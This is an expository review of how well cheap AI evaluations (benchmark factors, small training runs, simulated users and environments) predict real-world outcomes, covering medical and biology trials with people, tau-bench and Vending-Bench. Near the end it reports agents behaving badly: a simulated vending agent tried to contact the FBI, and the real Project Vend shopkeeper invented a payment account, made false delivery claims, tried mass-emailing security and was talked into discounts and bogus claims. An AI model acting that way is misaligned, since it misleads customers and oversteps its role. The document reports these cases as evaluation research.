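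Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, have perhaps the most impressive result for cheap testing. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and analysed them with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

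P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Krumdick and colleagues used a version with one general ability and several narrower ones. After fitting it to 55 models, they gave each remaining model questions one at a time, choosing each question for the information it would add to the answers so far. After 16 questions they could predict the model's scores on 112 tasks it had not seen, with an average error below seven percentage points. Taking the cost of each question into account reduced the text that a model had to process for this accuracy from 141,000 tokens (word fragments) to 22,000.

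An average error of seven points is small enough to distinguish a model that would score 40% from one that would score 70%, but too large to distinguish 62% from 65%. The method also needs a large set of answers from earlier models. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and include today's strongest systems. A preliminary check suggested that the results extend to them.

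The general factor in benchmark scores partly reflects progress over time, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the factor. Epoch AI warns that two benchmarks will correlate strongly if both include models from many years. A benchmark that easily separates this year's models from those of three years ago may therefore be little help to a buyer comparing two models released in the same month.

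It is also unclear why the factor exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them and the scores rise together. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world they would be a poor guide to any task that developers had not worked on. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, smaller pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models did better on agent tasks, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level would suggest. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the main component's share of the variation fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models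 arrived, but the later figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models.

Safety is a clearer exception. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models on eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on two tests of harmful requests correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on a test that rewards answering harmless questions. A single safety average would partly cancel out these differences. With a separate short test for each factor, 25 questions per test were enough to recover all three.

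All of this evidence concerns predicting one benchmark from others. Besides the ability they measure, benchmarks share features such as clear instructions and answers that someone can check. A factor common to them may therefore predict performance less well on work that lacks those features.

### A public ranking that did not carry over

A 2025 competition for industrial AI agents produced a much less encouraging result. Teams built agents to diagnose faults and plan maintenance on equipment such as chillers (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*). One track tested planning and the other tested execution. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's highest-scoring entry on 11 hidden scenarios covering new types of equipment.

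| | Planning (20 teams) | Execution (13 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the average score fell by 11 points, but the ranking stayed partly the same. In execution, the average barely changed, but the public ranking had no visible relation to the hidden one. Rank is therefore not always more stable than level, at least when level means the average over a whole group.

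Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance", which is too strong a claim to base on 13 teams. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, give a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the correlation and treat the result as "suggestive only". The public ranking could therefore be anything from badly misleading to moderately useful. The interval is evidence against a correlation near 0.9, like those in Ndzomga's study. For planning, a standard approximation gives a range of roughly 0.35 to 0.85, so even the better result could mean anything from a weak guide to a very good one.

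The tests were also very short. With 11 scenarios, a team that succeeds 55% of the time has a sampling error of up to about 15 points. If the teams' true success rates typically differed from the average by 10 points, two such tests would correlate at only about 0.3 even if they measured exactly the same skill. The public leader in execution dropped from 72.7 to 45.5, a difference of three scenarios. Execution scores took only five distinct values among the 13 teams, so many teams were tied.

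The competition therefore cannot show whether the public scenarios measured the wrong thing or both sets were too small. More teams would narrow the interval, but estimating a correlation of 0.7 to within plus or minus 0.1 would take about 100. Separating the two explanations would also require more scenarios per team. Other evidence suggests that agent rankings transfer only in part. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues cite an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks in which rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

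### Small training runs as proxies for large ones

AI developers use another kind of cheap test to choose training data for a large model. They train small models on each candidate dataset and see which dataset gives the best results. Checking whether this works is expensive because someone has to train large models on the losing datasets too.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models can predict which of two training datasets will produce the better large model. The study used 25 datasets and trained 1,050 models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with different random starting points. The ranking of datasets at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods of fitting a curve to results from several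 small sizes and extending it to the large one gave no better decisions for the same amount of computing.

The success rate depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small runs were already informative on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but predictions on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed close to chance until the runs were nearly full size. Small models often fail hard tasks, which makes the training datasets look equally bad. Magnusson and colleagues recovered some of the missing information by measuring the probability a small model gives to the correct answer, even if it would have chosen another. With this measure, predictions for two coding benchmarks were right about 80% of the time, up from near chance, but predictions for two mathematics benchmarks did not improve.

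Magnusson and colleagues chose training settings according to a model's size and used the same settings for every dataset, whereas a developer training a large model would normally tune them to the chosen dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that small runs should aim to predict how well each dataset performs after its own tuning. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far training moves the model's parameters at each step. In one comparison of two versions of a dataset, slightly increasing the learning rate reversed which one looked better.

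Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by considering a single training step. With learning rate η, the model's error changes by approximately −aη + cη². The number a measures how well the dataset pushes the model in a useful direction, and c measures how much overshooting adds to the error. Suppose dataset A has a = 10 and c = 10, and dataset B has a = 8 and c = 7 (invented values in arbitrary units). At a shared rate of 0.8, B reduces the error more, by 1.92 against 1.60. If each dataset gets its own best rate, A reduces it more, by 2.50 against 2.29. A also reduces it more at a very low shared rate, because the overshooting term almost disappears.

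They propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, with target models of up to 1 billion parameters that they tuned separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the small models' rankings of the datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the tuned large model's rankings. At the lower rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. A small model trained this way learns much less than it could, so its error becomes a worse predictor of how good the large model will be, even though it ranks the datasets more accurately.

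The one-step formula explains why rankings flip, but it does not guarantee that the low-rate ranking is right. If c were 30 for dataset A, A would still win at a tiny rate but lose after tuning. The evidence for the remedy therefore comes mainly from the experiments, along with a proof for a simplified type of model. Both the experiments and DataDecide stop at 1 billion parameters, far below the size of today's leading models, and only the largest developers could easily afford to repeat them at full scale.

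## Does a model's score on its own predict what people achieve with it?

A cheap test can predict how a more expensive one will rank agents or training datasets when neither test involves a human user. But someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to describe the headache, understand the reply and decide what to do. A test of the model alone doesn't measure what the person does, or compare the result with how they would have managed without the model.

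### A trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested three models alone and then tested people using the same models on the same cases. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined having the symptoms and chose which of five levels of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

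Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider, and their combined lists became the answer key for the second question. A participant who named any condition in the key got credit.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. To test the models alone, the researchers gave them the full text of each scenario and asked the same two questions.

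| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

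The average success rate at naming a correct condition fell from 94.9% for the models alone to about 69% in conversation, and to less than 34.5% in users' answers. As with the invented health chatbot, the losses multiply. About 72% of the models' success carried over into the conversations, and at most half of that carried over into the final answers (0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34). The last factor is not exactly the rate at which people followed the model, because some may have thought of a correct condition themselves.

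The first loss arose partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, such as focusing on a minor word in the user's message. In one case, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may partly explain the different advice.

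The second loss occurred when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of at most about 48% for the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, which participants overall did 43% of the time.

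The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between models and users. One match was enough and wrong answers were not penalised, so a longer list was more likely to succeed. A model answering alone can easily list more conditions than a person filling in a form. This matters less when comparing users with the control group, because both filled in the same form.

The level of care may matter more to a patient than the name of the condition, but the models alone chose the right level only 56.3% of the time. If every user had copied the model's choice, they would have beaten the 43% average by about 13 points, and by only about 6 points with Llama 3. Someone who saw only the 94.9% figure would expect a much larger benefit than the models could have provided in choosing the level of care, even with perfect communication.

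### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 of its questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's exam score on a condition with its users' results on the matching scenario. Three models and ten scenarios gave 30 comparisons for each of the two questions users answered.

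The exam score was higher than the users' score in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 for the level of care. In several cases the model scored over 80% on the exam while its users scored under 20%. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

The lack of correlation may be partly due to noise. Only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, so a single answer could move those scores by 17 and 10 points respectively. Three models are also too few to show whether exams rank models in the right order for users. That order may also change between stages. Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions on its own and mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation, but its users named slightly fewer than the other models' users did. These differences are small enough that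 some could be due to chance.

The second cheap test used simulated patients. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to play someone with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. GPT-4o then consulted one of the three models and answered the two questions. The researchers ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each pairing of model and scenario.

The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

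To see whether the simulation could at least identify the difficult scenarios, the researchers fitted a straight line for each model:

real users' score = a + b × simulated users' score

A slope b of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people did too. A slope of 0 would mean that the simulated score didn't help predict the real one.

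| Slope b | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of care | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes are close to zero for conditions, but those for level of care are harder to interpret. Simulated scores were nearly always 0% or 100%, and if real scores cover a narrower range, the slope will be well below 1 even when the simulation puts the scenarios in the right order. The simulation may still provide some information about which care decisions people find difficult. The study tried only one prompt and one model to simulate the patient, so it is weak evidence about other simulated users, such as the customers that developers simulate to test service agents.

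### Newer models and trials that found a benefit

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. They call their results a lower bound on performance, but are unsure whether higher exam scores will make models more useful to people. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers says that studies of newer models on triage (judging how urgently someone needs care) suggest that the same problems remain.

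Some newer evidence comes from tests without human users, and the results depend on the test's format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in two formats, one with exam-style constraints and one with messages like those a patient might write. The models' combined accuracy was 63.6% in one format and 70.1% in the other. Comparing a new model's triage score with the 2024 results is therefore risky unless the format is the same.

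Newer trials with real users suggest that better design can reduce the first loss. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among 517 participants who had received a diagnosis from a health professional, these four versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. A list counted as accurate if its top five entries included the diagnosis the participant reported.

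Doctors who read the same conversations listed less accurate diagnoses than the AI did. But Breda and colleagues had no group without AI, and they scored the model's diagnoses, not what people decided to do. Their study is good evidence that asking questions helps a model get the information it needs. It doesn't show whether people then choose well among the model's suggestions, and poor choices were the larger problem in the UK trial.

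*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" in medical benchmarks, which give the model a case that somebody has already organised. A real consultation starts earlier, with a patient who may not know which details matter.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 American adults used AI to prepare for medical appointments. Participants rated an agent that followed a structured procedure higher than a plain chatbot on the same model, and so did clinicians who did not know which version they were rating. A score for the model alone would not have shown this difference. The clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings, so expert grades for a conversation may be a poor guide to how useful the patient found it. This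 study also had no group without AI.

Medical students have gained much more from models than the UK public did. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4% without. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model gave the right diagnosis and none of the others did. Students know how to describe a case and can judge a list of suggestions. They also had more to gain on a rare disease than the public has on a common illness that the health service's website explains clearly. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their results might differ for rare conditions.

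Even trained users can rely too much on a model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 736 decisions by 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. The researchers did not tell the physicians that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they should not have.

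A newer model may already have been tested directly with the public. The registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists a trial with 6,360 participants, sponsored by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, that finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's registry page, the trial compared the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine. The results do not appear to be public yet.

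None of these scenario trials had real consequences for participants. The UK participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a frightened patient would. They also had a complete written description of the symptoms, which a patient does not have. Basu (2026), a physician commenting on a trial of a chatbot for patients awaiting specialist appointments, notes that evidence from live care is still scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* covers ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care. Its evidence on whether people act on a chatbot's advice came mostly from what they said they would do.

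### Biology at a computer

Governments and AI companies worry that models could help inexperienced people do dangerous biological work. To assess this risk, they have relied heavily on biology question sets, on which models now often outscore experts. Two studies from 2026 compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, one on computer tasks and the other on laboratory work. Both gave participants leading models from mid-2025, so model generation can't explain why their results differed so much.

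*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices on eight benchmarks. Ten participants without a science background answered most of the knowledge questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and programming experience, and typically did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

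Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, a ratio of about 3.5. The paper describes the participants with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, the novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. On a virology test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while the experts scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

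The models often did better alone:

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (biology research skills) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

The last row is the main exception, but a few participants had found questions from that exam online, which may have raised the novices' score. On the other benchmarks, part of the loss probably came from people who had a correct answer available and did not use it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is consistent with the physicians' false reliance, because following a model helps when it is right more often than the user, and these novices knew very little about the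 subject.

On one longer task, models showed no benefit: participants averaged 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the part of the work where models help most, finding the right information. They also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

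### Biology in a laboratory

All eight benchmarks leave out hands-on skill. A person can know what to do and still lack the steadiness, practice or trained eye to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that included this skill. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks that together stood in for a workflow relevant to biosecurity. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use leading models.

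Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These nine completions are too few to show whether the large benefit at a computer had disappeared. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with models to the rate without runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either cutting the rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

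The team chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of people to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they saw, the trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, was about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling.

Subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. A member of the trial team, writing for METR, says that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The predicted ratio, 2.25, lies within the trial's confidence interval. The trial more clearly contradicts the prediction that over a quarter of novices with models would finish. This matters for estimating risk because even doubling a very low success rate leaves it low.

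The group with models also showed signs of a modest benefit before the end of the workflow. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

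Participants' accounts support the idea that hands-on skill was part of the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what careful technique looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped less, while people without them increasingly thought models would have helped.

But hands-on skill cannot be the whole explanation. The team had expected keeping cells alive to be difficult because it depends on practice and judgement by eye, yet more than half the participants managed it without AI, and models seemed to help most on this task. On another task, the models often gave wrong technical details, a failure of knowledge that has little to do with manual skill. Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although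 heavier use did not clearly predict success.

### Were novices the right people to test?

Novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, so a trial with novices can understate how much a model helps someone with training. The medical students' results also suggest this. Hong and colleagues raise this possibility and warn against treating their result as a worst case. The writer at METR adds that many participants may be slow to learn to use AI well, and that outside developers may take months to build useful tools around a model.

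Both studies tested whether AI lets newcomers do work that previously required training. Novices are the right group for that question, but not for judging how much AI could help a team of specialists attempt something new. The METR post argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now. These trials will be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

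The laboratory trial is also out of date. Four new leading models appeared while it was running, and models have improved a great deal since then. No trial of similar size with 2026 models appears to be public. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, whereas a developer can run LAB-Bench on a new model in a short time. Cost is not the main obstacle, according to the METR post, which puts the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for creating LAB-Bench.

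## Can a simulated user or environment replace the real one?

The simulated patients in the UK medical trial did better than the real people, but that trial used only one simulator. Two research teams ran a stronger test in customer service. They used tau-bench, a popular benchmark in which a language model plays the customer, and replaced the model with real people.

### How tau-bench works

tau-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings, and a written policy that limits what it may do. The model playing the customer has private instructions. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

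The two models write to each other until the conversation ends. Unlike in an exam, the agent's messages affect what it has to deal with next. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database exactly matches the one correct final state, and whether the agent gave the customer any information the instructions call for.

The check can pass an agent that does nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. This can happen because the right response is sometimes to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged.

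### Replacing the simulator with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The same agent, GPT-5.2, then handled the same tasks with 31 simulators, four of them models trained specifically to imitate people.

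The researchers combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100:

index = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − E) + 100(1 − M)] / 6

The four D terms compare how simulators and people write, share information, ask for clarification and react when something goes wrong. Each is the average similarity over several measures. If a measure is m for the simulator and h for people, the similarity is 200 × min(m, h)/(m + h). For example, when GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained polite phrases, compared with 15.3% of people's, so the similarity is 48. E is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, calculated over five levels of task difficulty. M is the average gap between the ratings that the simulating model and the people gave the same conversations.

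The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D₁) | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Sharing information (D₂) | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification (D₃) | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors (D₄) | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate, 100(1 − E) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
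| Ratings, 100(1 − M) | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Over 40% of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7 comes from communication style, which includes how often the customer types a dash. The row for success rates matters much more for predicting how often an agent will succeed, and on that row DeepSeek was less than four points below the human groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet equalled the human groups there but scored only 60.3 overall. A simulator can therefore write very differently from a person and still give roughly the right success rates. These rates are only approximate, since even the human groups differed from one another by about eight points at a typical difficulty level.

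More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Scores rose with general ability among OpenAI's GPT models, but not in the other families. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The four specialised models scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to the simulators' behaviour: they tend to give complete information early, go along with the agent's mistakes, and seldom complain.

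In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person playing the customer typed just the name and postcode, and the agent failed to find the account. The person then tried a username, later could not say which order was the right one, and sent eight messages in all. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the same request in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number, and finished in three messages. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

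This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not show how much each habit contributes. A small follow-up experiment suggests that the habits are hard to change separately. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, as people do. But it also expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, up from 7% and further from the human rate of 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. The researchers tried only one such prompt, and a different one might work better.

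The automatic reward also agreed poorly with people's judgements. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. They therefore rated passed and failed conversations about equally favourably.

Either the customer or the program can be wrong. A customer cannot see the database and may be happy with an agent that has refunded the wrong card. The program accepts only one final state, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem in another acceptable way. A company would want to know both whether its records are right and whether its customers are satisfied, but the reward measures only the records. Simulated ratings are not a substitute for customers' ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale.

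### The choice of simulator and of customer

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on the retail half of tau-bench. They first changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator between tests of two agents could easily mistake this nine-point gain for an improvement in the agent.

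People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were set by how many of five simulated runs the agent had succeeded in, from none to all five, so its average success rate in simulation was 50%. With American participants the average was 45.2%, but the differences at individual levels were larger and went in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

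Some of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers selected them. An agent that can complete a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which would make the task look impossible. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the error at the 60% level, because the agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, and more simulated runs would probably have moved those tasks up, away from the human result. But each level contains only three tasks, and other tasks might give a different pattern.

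The accuracy of the simulation also depended on who the customer was:

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success rates remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% and 33.4%), although the older Black group had only 22 members. Because the researchers selected participants on both race and dialect, the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulation was least accurate for Indians and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap of 18.9 points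 for both.

A company that tests only with a standard simulator would not see that its agent serves some customers worse than others. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted the simulator to be less polite, its results moved closer to those of Black Americans, Indians and Kenyans, but further from those of white Americans and Nigerians.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40% and 62% respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures might spend too much time correcting the agent's actions and too little on helping it cope with confused customers.

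However, some of the human errors may have occurred because both studies used role-play. Someone paid to play a customer can forget that the new keyboard has to be backlit, which the program counts as a failure, while a real customer who wants a backlit keyboard is less likely to forget. Real customers might therefore do better than these participants. They might also do worse, since they have no written summary of their problem and may be angry about it.

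### A simulated shop and a real one

Developers also simulate whole environments. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' emails, using information about real wholesalers.

The program uses a formula to calculate what customers buy, so they can buy less when prices rise but cannot ask for a discount. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a normal price, a normal sales volume and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, charging 10% above the normal price would cut sales by about 20%. The program then adjusts for the day, season, weather and variety of products, and adds random variation.

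Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, while the one human who tried the task finished with $844. The comparison favours the model because the human's run lasted 67 simulated days, while Sonnet was still making sales after 102 days on average. Sonnet's results varied widely. In its worst run, it tried to stock the machine with goods that had not arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

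The real counterpart to Vending-Bench was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which Anthropic set up with Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the shop's second phase. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system, and the shop lost money.

Many of the losses came through conversations that the simulation had left out. Anthropic reports that employees persuaded the model to give them discount codes, used those codes to lower other prices, and got some items free. One employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, which led to more requests for metal cubes, and the model sold them below cost. The model also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request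 in mind.

A different kind of failure did appear first in the simulation and later in the real shop. The shop's model told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and later claimed it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, much as Sonnet had tried to reach the FBI in the simulation.

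In the second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, losing weeks became rare and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had also given the model better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic says it also helped that employees had grown tired of pressing for deals, so the profits do not show how well the newer models would have resisted the original pressure.

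Employees found new weaknesses instead. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the model was ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Another claimed, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI "chief executive". The model accepted the claim and eventually announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also found ways to get free goods from their own test installation.

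These cases show that failures missing from the simulation happen in practice, but they do not measure how much simulated profits differ from real ones. Vending-Bench's first results came from an older model than the shop used, and the two businesses sold different things. The shop was also partly artificial, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler and the customers worked at an AI company, which gave them unusual reasons to provoke the shopkeeper. It might have been easier to make money in an ordinary office.

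### What simulation can still do

Simulation is much faster than running a business. A Vending-Bench run takes five to ten hours and can cover more than 200 days of trading. Simulations can also be repeated. If Anthropic had opened only one shop with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and it had gone like the worst simulated run, nobody could have known that other runs would make a profit.

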